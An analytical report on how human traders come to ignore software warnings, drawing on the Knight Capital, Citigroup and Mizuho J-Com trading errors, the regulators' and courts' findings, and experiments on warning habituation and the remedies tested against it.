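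### Knight Capital's 97 emails

A US case from ten years earlier involved warnings that didn't require a click. Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for roughly a tenth of trading in listed US shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the firm's losses on 1 August 2012 to a faulty software update rather than a typing error.

Knight was installing new code on the eight servers of its order router. A technician missed one, and nobody checked the work. That server still contained an old function called "Power Peg", which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A later software change had separated Power Peg from the count of shares already traded, so it no longer stopped when an order was complete.

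When the market opened, the new orders activated the old function. In about 45 minutes, the server turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders to the market. Knight traded more than 397 million shares and lost over US$460m.

From about 8:01, orders for early trading ran into the same fault, and an internal system began emailing a group of staff about a "Power Peg disabled" error. It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed such messages as alerts, and staff generally did not review them. The SEC concluded that a procedure for including them in the firm's monitoring could have prevented the day's events.

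Citigroup's trader had well under a minute with a window that had to be dealt with before continuing, whereas Knight's staff had nearly an hour and a half to open the emails but none of them was required to. The wording of the emails may also have been unhelpful, because "disabled" could sound reassuring to anyone who did not know that Power Peg should have been removed from the server.

Knight needed to make someone responsible for the messages and give that person authority to delay using the new code. Citigroup needed a different remedy, because its warning had already reached the right person at the right moment. The SEC does not report how many similar emails Knight's staff received on ordinary days, so it is unclear whether earlier false alarms had taught them to ignore such messages. Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

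### Signs from 2020 and 2021

In August 2020, 21 months before the mistaken order, Citigroup's own auditors reported on two groups of trading desks in the US and the UK. The PRA quotes their finding that in Europe, the Middle East and Africa nobody was monitoring whether overrides of soft limits in PTE and another system were appropriate. The auditors warned that mistaken orders might get through and disrupt the market, and they rated only 66 per cent of the controls they tested as effective.

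The audit did not cover the Delta One desk, but that desk used the same software. In October 2020 a compliance review repeated the criticism of managers in the cash equities business.

The next month, a Delta One trader closed an accurate warning about price limits, in the incident described earlier. PTE was already combining all its soft and hard warnings in one window, and the trader said that people on the desk saw that window often. As in 2022, a later symptom exposed the error. The trader noticed that the orders were taking unusually long to execute and worked out why with a colleague. Citigroup then removed the faulty price limits, but the PRA mentions no change to the window.

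An audit of the Delta One desk that same month rated 61 per cent of 31 controls, 28 of them manual, as effective. Another November audit, of electronic execution, was less critical and judged the front office's monitoring of certain alerts to be effective. Eighteen months later, the Electronic Execution desk failed to escalate the 284 alerts.

Equity derivatives traders also changed a limit without the approval that the firm's policy required, which they did not know they needed. Between January 2020 and February 2021, they made about 985 such changes to a maximum value in a system that quotes prices to clients. Only 31 of the changes raised the maximum, so most were not attempts to loosen the control.

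In May 2021 a client's order produced more than a million child orders, at about 600 per second, until the exchange noticed. A software bug had switched off the check for duplicate orders four months earlier, so staff received no alerts.

In August 2020 the PRA wrote to firms across the market about the importance of hard and soft blocks on large trades. Citigroup replied in March 2021 that it had weaknesses in all 11 areas the letter raised, and it planned 59 remedial actions. It completed much of this work and kept the PRA informed, but the European basket limit was still missing in May 2022.

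If Citigroup had monitored overrides, as the auditors wanted, managers could have seen how often traders overrode the window and how many of the warnings were worth reading. They could have used those figures to check whether the window was still working as a control, although monitoring would not have blocked the trader's click.

### The pop-up or the missing limit

The FCA identified the lack of a hard limit on basket value as the "gravamen", or most serious part, of the firm's breaches. It also criticised the pop-up for mixing hard and soft warnings, showing only 18 lines, and letting traders override all the soft warnings without reading further. It wrote that good pop-ups "enable traders to pause, reflect and appropriately review" an order.

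That judgement also determined the fine. The FCA began with £480.8m, the revenue of the desks that used PTE from May 2013, when New York introduced its basket limit. It took 15 per cent of that sum for the seriousness of the breaches, reduced the result by 45 per cent for mitigating and other factors, and deducted 30 per cent because Citigroup settled early. This left a fine of £27,766,200.

The PRA examined four years of weak controls and listed both the pop-up and the missing hard limits among the particularly serious matters. Its fine, also after a 30 per cent discount, was £33.88m. When it explained the amount, the PRA called the lack of a basket limit "a conspicuous failing" and mentioned poor alerts only in a list of recurring themes. When it announced the fine, it blamed missing hard blocks and badly set controls and did not mention the pop-up.

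Linklaters, by contrast, places user interface design at the core of the incident. That fairly describes how the error arose, since the two size fields and the misleading value check were both part of the design. The regulators' emphasis is a more convincing explanation of why the order reached the market. The trader clicked through a short, accurate confirmation as well as a long, confusing list, so a better list might not have been enough, whereas a hard limit doesn't depend on anyone reading it.

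The FCA goes further and says that a hard limit on basket value would have prevented the incident. Neither regulator explains how such a limit would have treated a basket whose value was unavailable. The soft limit on basket value could not display the total because market data was missing, but it still produced a warning, and PTE calculated a total for the final confirmation. A hard limit would therefore probably have worked too, unless its software let baskets through when their value was unavailable.

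The case for a hard limit based on average daily volume is stronger, because it does not depend on the price of the index. According to the FCA, the 95 per cent limit already in place for other orders would have cancelled every order in the basket.

A lower limit on individual orders would have helped less, because the 291 orders that passed PTE could still have totalled up to US$73bn under the later limit of US$250m each.

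All four repairs that the FCA dates to May 2022 changed a threshold or added a hard limit, and none altered the pop-up. An independent reviewer, whom the PRA required Citigroup to appoint, concluded that the firm had taken positive steps to prevent a repeat. The reviewer also found that Citigroup had tested its systems separately but had never followed an order through all of them. The PRA notes that the firm had therefore not tested what would happen downstream if someone overrode a soft limit by mistake.

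The repairs block the largest errors but leave room for smaller ones. Suppose a trader means to sell a US$58m basket and enters US$580m. The total is far below the new US$4bn hard limit, and with 349 companies the average order is worth only US$1.7m. The main defence is the soft limit on basket value, which works only if the trader reads the warning.

German and Swiss regulators also fined the group. BaFin's *Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG* (2024) announces a €12.975m penalty for inadequate trading thresholds and failure to prevent mistaken orders. The Swiss exchange's regulator, SIX Exchange Regulation, imposed a CHF 500,000 fine on similar grounds. Its published decision does not name the firm, but Insurance Journal (2025) identifies it as Citigroup.

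Nasdaq Helsinki's disciplinary committee gave more weight to the overrides. It fined the firm €350,000, after Nasdaq Stockholm had fined the firm SEK 6m. According to Finextra, the committee considers controls inadequate if a single trader can bypass one warning after another. It called the mistake unintentional and "quite easily recurring", and thought it reasonable to expect a firm's systems to stop it. The committee's objection would still apply if the warnings had been well laid out, because the trader who made the error could still have dismissed them.

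Citigroup described the event as "an individual error that was identified and corrected within minutes", as quoted in The Irish Times' *Citigroup fined over €70m for ‘fat finger’ trading error* (2024). The timing is accurate, but the error was identified and corrected by the trader who made it, not by either of the teams assigned to monitor orders.

### Inattention without a measured cause

Both UK cases ended in settlements. Citigroup did not dispute the FCA's findings, according to the FCA (2024), and no tribunal tested them. This matters little for the number of messages or the time of a click, but more for judgements about what another control would have prevented, because nobody had to defend those judgements against an opposing expert.

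The regulators established that the trader overrode the warnings without reading the whole list, but not why. The PRA found that traders could click through the warnings "with ease", which describes the software rather than the traders' habits. Neither regulator measured habituation or reported how often the window appeared, how many messages it usually contained, or how many of those messages pointed to a real error.

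Habituation is a plausible explanation. The trader in the November 2020 incident said the window appeared frequently, and managers did not monitor overrides in PTE. This fits Linklaters's suggestion that traders learned from the interface to click through, but the only evidence that the window appeared frequently is that trader's remark, made 18 months earlier after a different mistake.

Explanations other than habituation also fit the same 40 seconds. The trader had just seen the expected figure of 58 million and may have assumed that any warning was wrong. A data feed and the Excel add-in were both unavailable on the bank holiday, so a long list of messages could have looked like another technical fault. The trader may also have been in a hurry to hedge the client's trade. Any of these could lead someone to dismiss a warning on their first day using the software.

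PTE's logs might have helped distinguish these explanations. If traders had closed the window more and more quickly over the months, whatever it contained, that would suggest habituation. If they usually stopped to read it and this trader did not, the false value check or the pressures of that morning would be a better explanation.

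## Why people stop reading repeated warnings

Computer security researchers have measured how people's attention to warnings changes over time by repeatedly showing them similar warnings and recording their eye movements, brain activity and clicks. Citigroup's regulators did not measure this in its traders. The warnings in these studies concern suspicious websites and software rather than share orders, but the results give some idea of how quickly attention falls, how much of the fall is involuntary and which remedies slow it.

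### How quickly attention falls

Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found that activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning, and fell further with later exposures (*How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, 2015). They used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks blood flow as a sign of brain activity.

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) tracked the decline in attention to warnings over a working week. Fifteen people at a US university lay in a scanner at the same time each day for five days while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Each day they saw 40 security warnings four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software, and rated how severe each warning was. Half the warnings always looked the same, while the rest rotated through four designs with features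 such as a red background or a jiggling window.

The researchers counted fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. The average fell from 9.1 per three-second display on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Within a day, each repetition reduced fixations by about 0.31 for an unchanging warning and about 0.20 for a changing one. Attention recovered by about 0.37 fixations overnight, not enough to offset the decline over the week.

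Vance and colleagues acknowledge that someone may recognise a warning at a glance and still respond correctly, so fewer fixations do not necessarily mean worse decisions. To find out whether inattention causes mistakes, researchers need a task in which the right answer suddenly changes.

In *Your Attention Please* (2013), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues asked online workers to spend five minutes answering the same dialog as many times as they could, and 872 people finished. A status line in the dialog counted how many they had dismissed, and only the "Yes" button worked. Partway through, the status line changed to an instruction to press "No" to finish early, and the "No" button began to work. Only 14 per cent of those with a plain dialog pressed "No" the first time they could. Most of the others clicked "Yes" again, although reading the status line would have let them stop work on full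 pay.

A follow-up study, *Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014), varied how many dialogs people saw before the instruction appeared. *Replication* (Busse, Fahl and colleagues, 2019) repeated part of this experiment with the original software and 570 people. In both studies, some participants had to sweep the mouse across the status line before "Yes" would work, a design called "swipe". The table shows the share of participants who followed the new instruction at once, calculated from the counts for both studies in *Replication*.

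| Dialogs seen before the change | Plain, 2014 | Plain, 2019 | Swipe, 2014 | Swipe, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 28% | 58% | 55% |
| 3 | 40% | 22% | 58% | 44% |
| 20 | 21% | 15% | 55% | 37% |

With the plain dialog, people in both studies noticed the change less often after 20 dialogs than after one. They also moved through the dialogs faster. In the replication, people who saw one ordinary dialog spent a median of 9.3 seconds on it. Those who saw three spent 3.0 seconds on the last one, and those who saw 20 spent 2.0 seconds.

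But repetition within the experiment explains only part of the failure. In the replication, 72 per cent of people missed the instruction after a single earlier dialog. They had probably dismissed many pop-ups before the study, and the researchers had told them to answer as many dialogs as possible, a pressure that traders would recognise.

Vance and colleagues also ran a three-week experiment, because a session of a few minutes is a poor imitation of working life. They asked students to install and rank three apps each weekday on their own Android phones, using an app store that the researchers secretly controlled. Before each download, the store displayed a warning that listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told the students to reject any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record sound at any time or sell their browsing data,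 and used a quiz to confirm that the students knew this list.

The 102 students in the analysis saw an average of only about five warnings a day over 15 working days. Even so, those whose warnings always looked the same went from rejecting 87 per cent of the risky apps at the start to 55 per cent at the end.

Habituation can also spread from one kind of message to another. *The Fog of Warnings*, which combines two field experiments with a brain-imaging study, examines how getting used to ordinary notifications weakens the response to security warnings. This may happen even when people can consciously tell the two apart. If the same is true of traders, a well-calibrated soft limit that rarely fires could still lose its effect because its warning window looks like the one used for routine messages.

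### Involuntary fading or a reasonable bet

One explanation is habituation, in which the brain responds less to something as it is repeated. In *Users Aren't (Necessarily) Lazy* (2014), Anderson, Vance and colleagues concluded from brain scans that habituation is a natural consequence of how the brain works, not a sign of carelessness. Responses to pictures of ordinary software also declined, but less steeply than responses to warnings.

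People may also choose to ignore warnings because the warnings are usually wrong, which is a form of confirmation fatigue. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in 2009 that it can be rational for computer users to reject security advice.

Whether that choice makes sense depends on who bears the loss. Suppose checking an order takes two minutes of a trader's time, worth US$10, and one warning in 527 points to a real error, as with the tight limit in the earlier example. Finding one error then costs about US$5,270 in checks. A bank that could lose millions on a single order should want its traders to make every check. But an individual trader could reasonably ignore the warnings, because each check means giving up two minutes, and perhaps a better price, to guard against a mistake that may never happen in the trader's career.

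The two explanations make different predictions about what would happen if a firm or a researcher changed one thing and left the rest alone.

| Change | If attention fades involuntarily | If people are weighing the odds |
|---|---|---|
| New design, same accuracy | More people read the warning | Little difference |
| Larger penalty for a wrong click | Little difference | More people read it |
| Fewer false alarms, same total number of warnings | Little difference | More people read it, once they learn of the change |
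| A break from warnings | Attention recovers | Little difference |

The app-store experiment tested the first of these. A second group of students saw warnings that changed design each time, and by the end they rejected 76 per cent of risky apps, compared with 55 per cent in the group whose warnings stayed the same. A new colour or animation does not make an app more dangerous, so students who were only weighing the risk should have rejected risky apps at the same rate in both groups. The 21-point difference is good evidence for involuntary fading.

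Vance and colleagues consider whether students learned that the threat was empty, since nothing bad happened to those who installed a risky app. This was true of both groups, so it cannot easily explain the difference between them, but it might explain why even the students with changing warnings fell from 87 to 76 per cent. An excess of false alarms is a less likely cause, because 37 per cent of the warnings did list a forbidden permission. Another possible explanation is that some students in the second group chose to read the warnings because they took a new design as a hint that the content was new too. Every student in that group noticed that the design kept changing.

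The effect of cash rewards supports the other explanation. In their main experiment, Busse and colleagues asked 1,236 online workers to accept messages signed by the University of Bonn and refuse those signed "Unknown". Some workers earned 2.5 or 10 cents for each correct acceptance, up to 50 cents, and lost the whole bonus if they accepted an "Unknown" message. The share of wrong choices was 12 percentage points lower with the smaller reward than with none, and 14 points lower with the larger one.

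The bonus also made a clear difference among workers who had first been through 20 safe messages. The typical worker with no money at stake accepted the first unsafe message, while more than half of those with a 50-cent bonus to lose never accepted one. Such a small bonus should not have made so much difference if inattention were entirely involuntary.

Repetition still led to more mistakes among workers with a plain dialog, whose share of wrong choices was 16 percentage points higher after 20 safe messages than after one. The statistical model Busse and colleagues selected has no interaction between money and repetition, which suggests that money made people more careful but didn't stop the effect of repetition.

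But the 16 points may not be due to repetition alone. Workers who saw one safe message at the start then saw a series in which about half the messages were unsafe, while those who started with 20 safe messages saw only a few unsafe ones among the next 41. The second group therefore had both more repetition and rarer threats, and people who were weighing the odds would have relaxed because the threats were rarer.

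The third prediction, about accuracy, matters most to a firm deciding where to set its limits, but the evidence on it is the least direct. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings shown to Firefox and Chrome users in ordinary browsing. Both browsers warned about sites that install malicious software and about phishing sites, which trick visitors into giving away passwords. These warnings were almost always right. The browsers also showed an SSL warning when they could not verify a site's identity. An attacker can cause this, but so can a badly configured server, and the browser usually can't tell which.

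| Warning | Accuracy | Firefox users who clicked through | Chrome users who clicked through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | Nearly always right | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | Nearly always right | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Unverified identity (SSL) | Many false alarms | 33.0% | 70.2% |

In both browsers, people were much more likely to heed the accurate warnings. That fits the idea that ignoring a warning can be a reasonable bet, but the warnings also differed in design, number and the harm they described. Chrome users saw nearly three times as many SSL warnings as malicious-software warnings, so repetition alone could have produced the same pattern.

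Click speed is equally ambiguous. About half of the clicks through Chrome's most common SSL error came within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates, which were less common. People also clicked through the common error more often, 82 per cent of the time against 57 per cent. Akhawe and Felt regard this as a sign of warning fatigue, but they also point out that regular visitors to an affected site expect the common error because it appears on every visit, while an expired certificate may surprise them. A regular visitor who clicks quickly could be habituated or simply well informed.

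None of these studies varied the accuracy of warnings while holding their number and design constant. The browser data are consistent with the assumption behind a looser soft limit, but they don't establish how much a given improvement in accuracy would increase attention.

The evidence on breaks is weaker still. In the scanner study, eye movements and brain activity partly recovered overnight, but by the fifth day the recovery in brain activity was no longer significant. In the app-store experiment, the odds that a student rejected a risky app were about twice as high after a break of a day or more. That estimate is imprecise, and the effect could arise simply because people are less tired after a night's sleep.

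Both explanations therefore have experimental support, and both may apply to the same person at different times. A trader could learn in the first month that a certain warning is almost never right and choose to skip it. By the sixth month, the trader may no longer notice it. If the firm then changes the threshold so that half the warnings are right, the trader no longer has a good reason to skip them, but may take a long time to find out because they have stopped looking. A firm that improves its limits may also need to change how the warning looks and tell traders why.

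### Remedies and how long they last

The remedies below are meant to make people read a warning while still letting them override it. The comparisons come from the app-store experiment and the 2013 dialog experiment. A higher percentage is better in every row.

| Remedy | What the researchers measured | Without it | With it | Length of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the design each time | Risky apps rejected | 55% | 76% | 15 working days |
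| Yellow text on black | New instruction noticed at once | 14% | 15% | 2.5 minutes |
| Moving highlight and forced wait | New instruction noticed at once | 14% | 59% | 2.5 minutes |
| Swipe across the text | New instruction noticed at once | 14% | 58% | 2.5 minutes |
| Retype the text | New instruction noticed at once | 14% | 74% | 2.5 minutes |

The largest effects come from the shortest tests. The two experiments measured different behaviour over very different periods, so the table does not show that retyping works better than changing the design.

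The app store varied the appearance of its warning, using 16 versions and giving each student a fresh set of four every four days. This slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. The experiment ran for only three weeks, so it can't show whether the 21-point advantage would last through a trader's years at one desk. Designers would also eventually run out of versions that people had not seen. Vance and colleagues report that in an earlier brain-imaging study of 25 people, only four of 12 variations stood out for holding attention.

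A bright colour can make a warning stand out at first, but the effect soon wears off. In a 2013 study, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested dialogs with yellow text on a black background. In one experiment, workers who thought they were reviewing online games saw a dialog for the first time, asking them to install software from "Miicr0s0ft". The software was installed by 61 per cent of those who saw a plain dialog and 39 per cent of those who saw the yellow text. In another experiment, where people had already seen the same dialog many times, the yellow text worked no better than the plain version.

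The plain dialog in the first test barely helped people tell safe software from unsafe. When the publisher's name was spelled correctly, 63 per cent installed the software, only two percentage points more than when the name was obviously false.

A forced delay can make people think or make them give up. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested this with a dialog that requested extra permissions for an online game. One version requested access to every file on the computer, and the other requested only permission to store a website cookie, which is harmless.

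| Dialog | Granted access to all files | Granted the harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 51% | 57% |
| Moving highlight, 5-second wait | 27% | 36% |
| Moving highlight, 10-second wait | 19% | 24% |

Doubling the wait reduced both kinds of approval, so the extra five seconds did not help people tell the requests apart. Only 34 to 37 people saw each version with a wait. A trader with a client's order to fill cannot give up as easily as someone reviewing a free game. On a trading desk, a longer wait would probably turn away fewer good orders than it did here, but traders would have a strong reason to resent it.

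Swiping, which requires people to move the mouse over the important text, worked almost as well as a forced wait. At first it took them a median of 37 seconds, mostly because they had to learn what to do, but with practice the time fell below five seconds. In the 2019 replication, the success rate fell from 55 per cent after one dialog to 37 per cent after 20, which undermines the 2014 evidence that swiping was nearly immune to habituation. Swiping still beat the plain dialog by 22 points after 20 exposures. People can learn to make the gesture without reading the words, and they may have begun to do so within those 20 dialogs.

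Retyping had the best results in the 2013 experiment and is the closest to ESMA's recommendation that traders re-enter an order's parameters. But it is slow, and Busse and colleagues report that people in the 2014 study got no faster at it with practice and that many found it annoying.

Retyping also doesn't guarantee a good decision. Of 96 people who had to type the publisher's name before they could install the suspicious software, 31 typed it and went ahead. Eight of those 31 could not afterwards pick the name, "Miicr0s0ft", from a list. The other 23 could, but had installed the software anyway. In pilot tests, people who did this often said that their antivirus software would protect them. Traders who rely on a later hard limit might reason the same way.

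Retyping a quantity also achieves little if the trader copies it from the screen. The step would be more useful if the trader had to enter a figure that the mistake had distorted, such as the order's total value in dollars, and had to get it from the client's instruction.

Akhawe and Felt found little sign that extra clicks deter people. Chrome's warnings about malicious software and phishing took two clicks to dismiss and Firefox's took one, yet Chrome's users dismissed them more often. Firefox's SSL warning took three clicks to dismiss, and about 85 per cent of those who made the first two also made the third. The researchers suggest that people decide once, when a warning appears, and then click as many times as necessary. Citigroup's trader, who clicked through two windows in a row, may have done the same.

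People rarely look for details that a warning leaves out. Chrome users clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6 per cent of SSL warnings, and none of the Firefox users in the sample opened "Technical Details". Chrome described the specific error in the warning's main text, and users' decisions varied widely with the type of error. Firefox put that information in a second dialog, where users confirmed at nearly the same rate whatever the error was. A warning that an order is 340 times the usual size should therefore state the multiple in the first line, not behind a link or at the bottom of a list.

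Shorter text does not always make people heed a warning. When Bravo-Lillo and colleagues simplified the button labels in the fake-publisher experiment, 48 per cent of people still installed the suspicious software. Visual design can have a larger effect. Google later redesigned Chrome's SSL warning so that its appearance steered users towards the safe choice, and the share who heeded it rose from 37 to 62 per cent. But steering people is different from informing them, and a design that makes cancelling look like the obvious choice only hinders a trader whose order is correct.

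Akhawe and Felt advise designers to limit the number of warnings people see. One way is to stop repeating a question that someone has already answered. By default, Firefox remembered a user's decision to trust a site with an SSL error, while Chrome asked again at every visit. This may be one reason Chrome's users clicked through more than twice as often, but it also distorts the comparison. If someone leaves one faulty site and proceeds to a second one nine times, Firefox records two warnings and one click-through (50 per cent), while Chrome records ten warnings and nine click-throughs (90 per cent).

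The same distortion would affect a firm's override rate. If a trader has one client who regularly sends large but genuine orders, one sound judgement about that client could account for hundreds of overrides. The software could store that judgement and stop showing warnings for orders within the client's usual range. It would then also show no warning for a mistaken order within that range, so each exception would need an upper bound and an expiry date.

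The last remedy is to block the action instead of relying on people to read a warning. In 2010 Strom and colleagues published a randomised trial of a near-hard stop, a block on a drug order that doctors could not dismiss with a click. The block changed what doctors prescribed, but the trial ended early because it had delayed treatment. As Citigroup found in 2018, when a block stops a correct order, someone has to notice quickly and be able to get round it.

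### How far traders resemble the people in these studies

None of the experiments and field studies described here included traders. The participants were mostly online workers earning a dollar or less, university students and people browsing the web. They closely resemble traders in some respects, particularly in being under pressure to work quickly and seeing many false alarms.

Traders, however, can check a warning more easily than web users can. Someone who sees an SSL warning often cannot tell whether an attacker or a careless administrator caused it. A trader who meant to sell US$58m of shares needs only to compare that figure with the one on the screen. Clear information should therefore help traders more than it helped Chrome's users, provided traders look at it.

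Expertise may make people more likely to ignore warnings. Akhawe and Felt found that people who used Linux or test versions of a browser, whom they assumed to be more technically skilled, often clicked through warnings at higher rates. For Firefox's phishing warning, the rate was 35 per cent among Linux users and 9 per cent among Windows users, although Linux gives no extra protection against phishing. But Linux users were less likely than Windows users to click through Chrome's warning about malicious software. If skill does make people more confident, an experienced trader could be more likely than a novice to assume that a warning is a false alarm.

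In the experiment by Busse and colleagues, a 50-cent bonus reduced wrong choices. The workers could lose it within minutes and knew that some messages were unsafe. Traders have far more money at stake, and possibly their jobs, but they may go years without a serious error. A remote risk of a large loss may not hold their attention as well as a frequent risk of a small one.

Participants in the repeated-dialog experiments only had to answer dialogs, whereas warnings interrupt a trader's other work, which could make traders less attentive than the online workers. But laboratory studies can exaggerate carelessness. In earlier experiments with a similar Firefox SSL warning, between 55 and 80 per cent of people clicked through it, compared with the 33 per cent that Akhawe and Felt measured in normal use. In one of those experiments, 46 per cent of participants said they had clicked because they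 felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task.

Traders who enter orders are probably more like doctors than web users. Doctors also enter orders into software that checks them against rules, work under time pressure, and have the training to judge whether an alert is right. Traders who watch for suspended orders are more like nurses responding to bedside monitors, whose alarms concern the patient's condition and not an instruction the nurse has just typed.

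A trading firm could run the 2013 experiment on its own desk instead of relying on these analogies. The software could occasionally add a line to an ordinary warning on a correct order, asking the trader to press a different button. The firm could then count how many traders did so, without putting any order at risk. If it gave half the desk a new warning design, about 20 traders in each group would usually be enough to detect an effect as large as that of a forced wait. Detecting a smaller improvement, of about 12 points, would take well over 100 traders in each group or many repeated tests of the same people. Repeating the test after six months would show whether the benefit had lasted, which a three-week experiment cannot show.

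## Who may override a warning

The remedies above aim to make the person at the screen pay attention. A firm can instead give somebody else the power to dismiss a warning. In 2005, Mizuho Securities let employees override warnings on their own orders. After its error, Japan's brokers proposed to reserve that power for managers. At Goldman Sachs in 2013, support staff lifted automatic blocks although nobody had told them about the software change that triggered the blocks.

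### 610,000 shares at one yen

Shares in J-Com began trading on the Tokyo Stock Exchange on 8 December 2005. A client asked Mizuho to sell one share at ¥610,000, but at 9:27 a.m. a Mizuho employee entered an order to sell 610,000 shares at ¥1. The order was for about 42 times the 14,500 shares that J-Com had issued.

Because the price and quantity were swapped, multiplying them still gave ¥610,000. According to the Tokyo Stock Exchange, the displayed bid price was ¥672,000. At that price, the order was worth about ¥410bn.

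The employee's terminal showed a warning that read "Beyond price limit", according to Takashi Senzu's *証券取引所が取引参加者に対して負う責任* (2013), a case study of the exchange's legal responsibilities. The employee pressed Enter twice, which activated a function called "Ignore", and the order went to the exchange.

The warning was about the price, not the quantity, which was the dangerous part of the mistake. Because buyers were bidding ¥672,000, a single share offered at ¥1 would still have sold for far more. An employee who believed the order was for one share could have understood the warning and still expected no harm. A warning that the order exceeded the number of shares in existence would have been much harder to dismiss.

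The exchange bases a new stock's daily price limits on its first traded price. J-Com had not yet traded, so there was no daily limit for the price to exceed, and Senzu does not explain what the terminal compared the price with. The employee might have taken the message for a quirk of first-day trading, though there is no evidence of this.

Mizuho offered a different explanation. In The Yomiuri Shimbun's *Data entry error behind stock order snafu for Mizuho Securities* (2005), a spokesman said the warning appeared "from time to time", so the employee "must have ignored it carelessly". The spokesman was guessing at the employee's reasons, within two days of the error and without a count of earlier warnings. His guess does fit the app-store experiment, in which students grew less careful after only a few warnings a day.

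Brokers already knew about this kind of slip. In November 2001 UBS Warburg offered 610,000 shares of Dentsu, another new listing, at ¥16 each when it meant to sell 16 shares at ¥610,000. The Yomiuri Shimbun reports that Deutsche Securities also mixed up price and quantity the following month.

Mizuho tried to cancel the J-Com order after 85 seconds, but a fault in the exchange's software prevented the cancellation. Sales continued until Mizuho bought back most of the shares.

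*ジェイコム株誤発注事件* (Tojo, 2010), a summary of the later court judgment, reports that an exchange employee assigned to watch J-Com noticed at 9:28 that the pattern of orders had changed sharply. The employee suspected a mistake because Mizuho's order exceeded 5,000 trading units, the threshold for an unusual order under the exchange's procedures. The exchange telephoned Mizuho less than two minutes after the order arrived.

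The exchange employee did not know what the client wanted, but could see the quantity and had no reason to assume it was right. The episode does not show which of these advantages mattered more. A warning about quantity might have been enough for the Mizuho employee to catch the error too.

### What the court found

Mizuho sued the exchange for its losses, and the Tokyo District Court gave judgment on 4 December 2009. Tojo lists four faults that the court found in Mizuho's handling of orders:

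- Mizuho had never told its staff how to respond to warnings.
- It had distributed a manual, but the employee who placed the order had not read it.
- It had no order limit based on the number of shares a company had issued.
- It did not require a double check of an order after a warning appeared.

The court considered these faults seriously careless. It took the same view of the employee, who had confused price with quantity and then sent the order without checking what the warning meant.

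That last finding differs slightly from the spokesman's account. Instructions might have helped if the employee did not know what the message meant. They would have helped less if the employee understood it but assumed it was a false alarm, in which case Mizuho would have needed a better-calibrated warning or another person's consent. A hard limit based on shares issued would have blocked the order in either case.

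The court also faulted Mizuho because the person registered as responsible for its trading was absent and the exchange's calls did not reach a deputy. One employee who answered said someone was probably dealing with the matter, then hung up. Nasdaq had similar trouble finding the right person at Citigroup in 2022.

### How much blame an ignored warning deserves

The court assigned 30 per cent of the fault to Mizuho and 70 per cent to the exchange, but only for losses from trades after 9:35 a.m. The exchange's rules exempted it from liability unless it had acted intentionally or with gross negligence, and the court decided that it was grossly negligent in failing to halt trading in J-Com by that time. Mizuho therefore bore all the losses from earlier trades.

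| Step in the calculation | Amount |
|---|---|
| Mizuho's claim | ¥41.6bn |
| Loss from 9:35 a.m. onwards | ¥15.0bn |
| The exchange's 70 per cent share | ¥10.5bn |
| Addition for Mizuho's legal fees | ¥0.2bn |
| Award before interest | ¥10.7bn |

The exchange owed about 26 per cent of what Mizuho had claimed. It paid ¥13.2bn, including interest, two weeks after the judgment, according to an exchange notice published by Mondo Visione (2013).

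The court gave the exchange the larger share because it ran one of the world's biggest markets on a defective core system. Its staff had also seen the order and delayed a halt without properly considering the consequences.

Senzu considers Mizuho's 30 per cent share too low, because a professional broker should not have ignored a warning and offered 610,000 shares at ¥1. Senzu compares Mizuho to a householder who starts a fire through gross negligence and then blames the firefighters for being slow to put it out.

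Tojo also thinks Mizuho was more to blame than the exchange, but finds the final sum about right. Tojo argues that an exchange designs its system for brokers who understand its warnings and respond to them. In an earlier case, someone died after climbing an umpire's chair at a school tennis court from a side not meant for climbing. Japan's Supreme Court held that users are responsible for avoiding abnormal uses that nobody could foresee. The analogy is imperfect, because the designers of a button labelled "Ignore" must have foreseen that people would press it.

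Critics of the reduction argued by analogy that if a fire alarm fails, its manufacturer cannot demand that the person who started the fire share the cost. Most participants in a discussion of Tojo's paper rejected this argument and accepted that some reduction was fair.

In *システム開発・運用と重過失*, a commentary on the appeal, Masao Yanaga (2013) makes a similar point with a medical example. If a patient is injured through their own mistake and a hospital's poor treatment then causes lasting harm, a court would not normally reduce the hospital's liability because of the patient's mistake.

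The disagreement is largely about which losses are in question. The ignored warning helped cause every sale, since nothing would have been sold without the order. But Mizuho had already borne the whole loss up to 9:35, and Yanaga's objection concerns only the later losses, which a timely halt would have prevented. Senzu would instead hold the exchange responsible for the entire loss, arguing that its system was defective from the start, and then give Mizuho a larger share of the blame. Under that approach, Mizuho's share would have to be about 74 per cent to produce the same award.

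The Tokyo High Court dismissed Mizuho's appeal on 24 July 2013. According to Yanaga, the court found the exchange grossly negligent for failing to halt trading by 9:35, but not for failing to find the software fault, because experts disagreed about how easy the fault was to find. It also upheld a reduction in damages for Mizuho's poor order controls. Mizuho announced a further appeal the following month.

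Neither Senzu nor Tojo considers how often the warning had been a false alarm. If nearly every earlier warning had been false, the employee would look less careless for dismissing this one, but Mizuho's decision to rely on such a warning would look worse. The court did not have to separate the employee's fault from Mizuho's, because an employer suing for its own losses is responsible for its employees' mistakes as well as its own.

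### The Japanese proposals of 2006

The Japan Securities Dealers Association set up its working group 11 days after the J-Com order. Both Mizuho and the Tokyo Stock Exchange had members on it. Its proposals of March 2006 covered all four faults that the court found more than three years later.

Under the scheme described earlier, only a designated manager or a delegate could release an order above the soft limit, never the person placing it. The firm's written rules had to specify who could be a delegate.

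The group proposed a maximum order for exchanges of 30 per cent of a company's listed shares, which was also the ceiling for each broker's own hard limit. If J-Com had listed all 14,500 of its shares, the maximum would have been 4,350. Mizuho's order was 140 times that, so nobody at Mizuho could have approved it under these limits.

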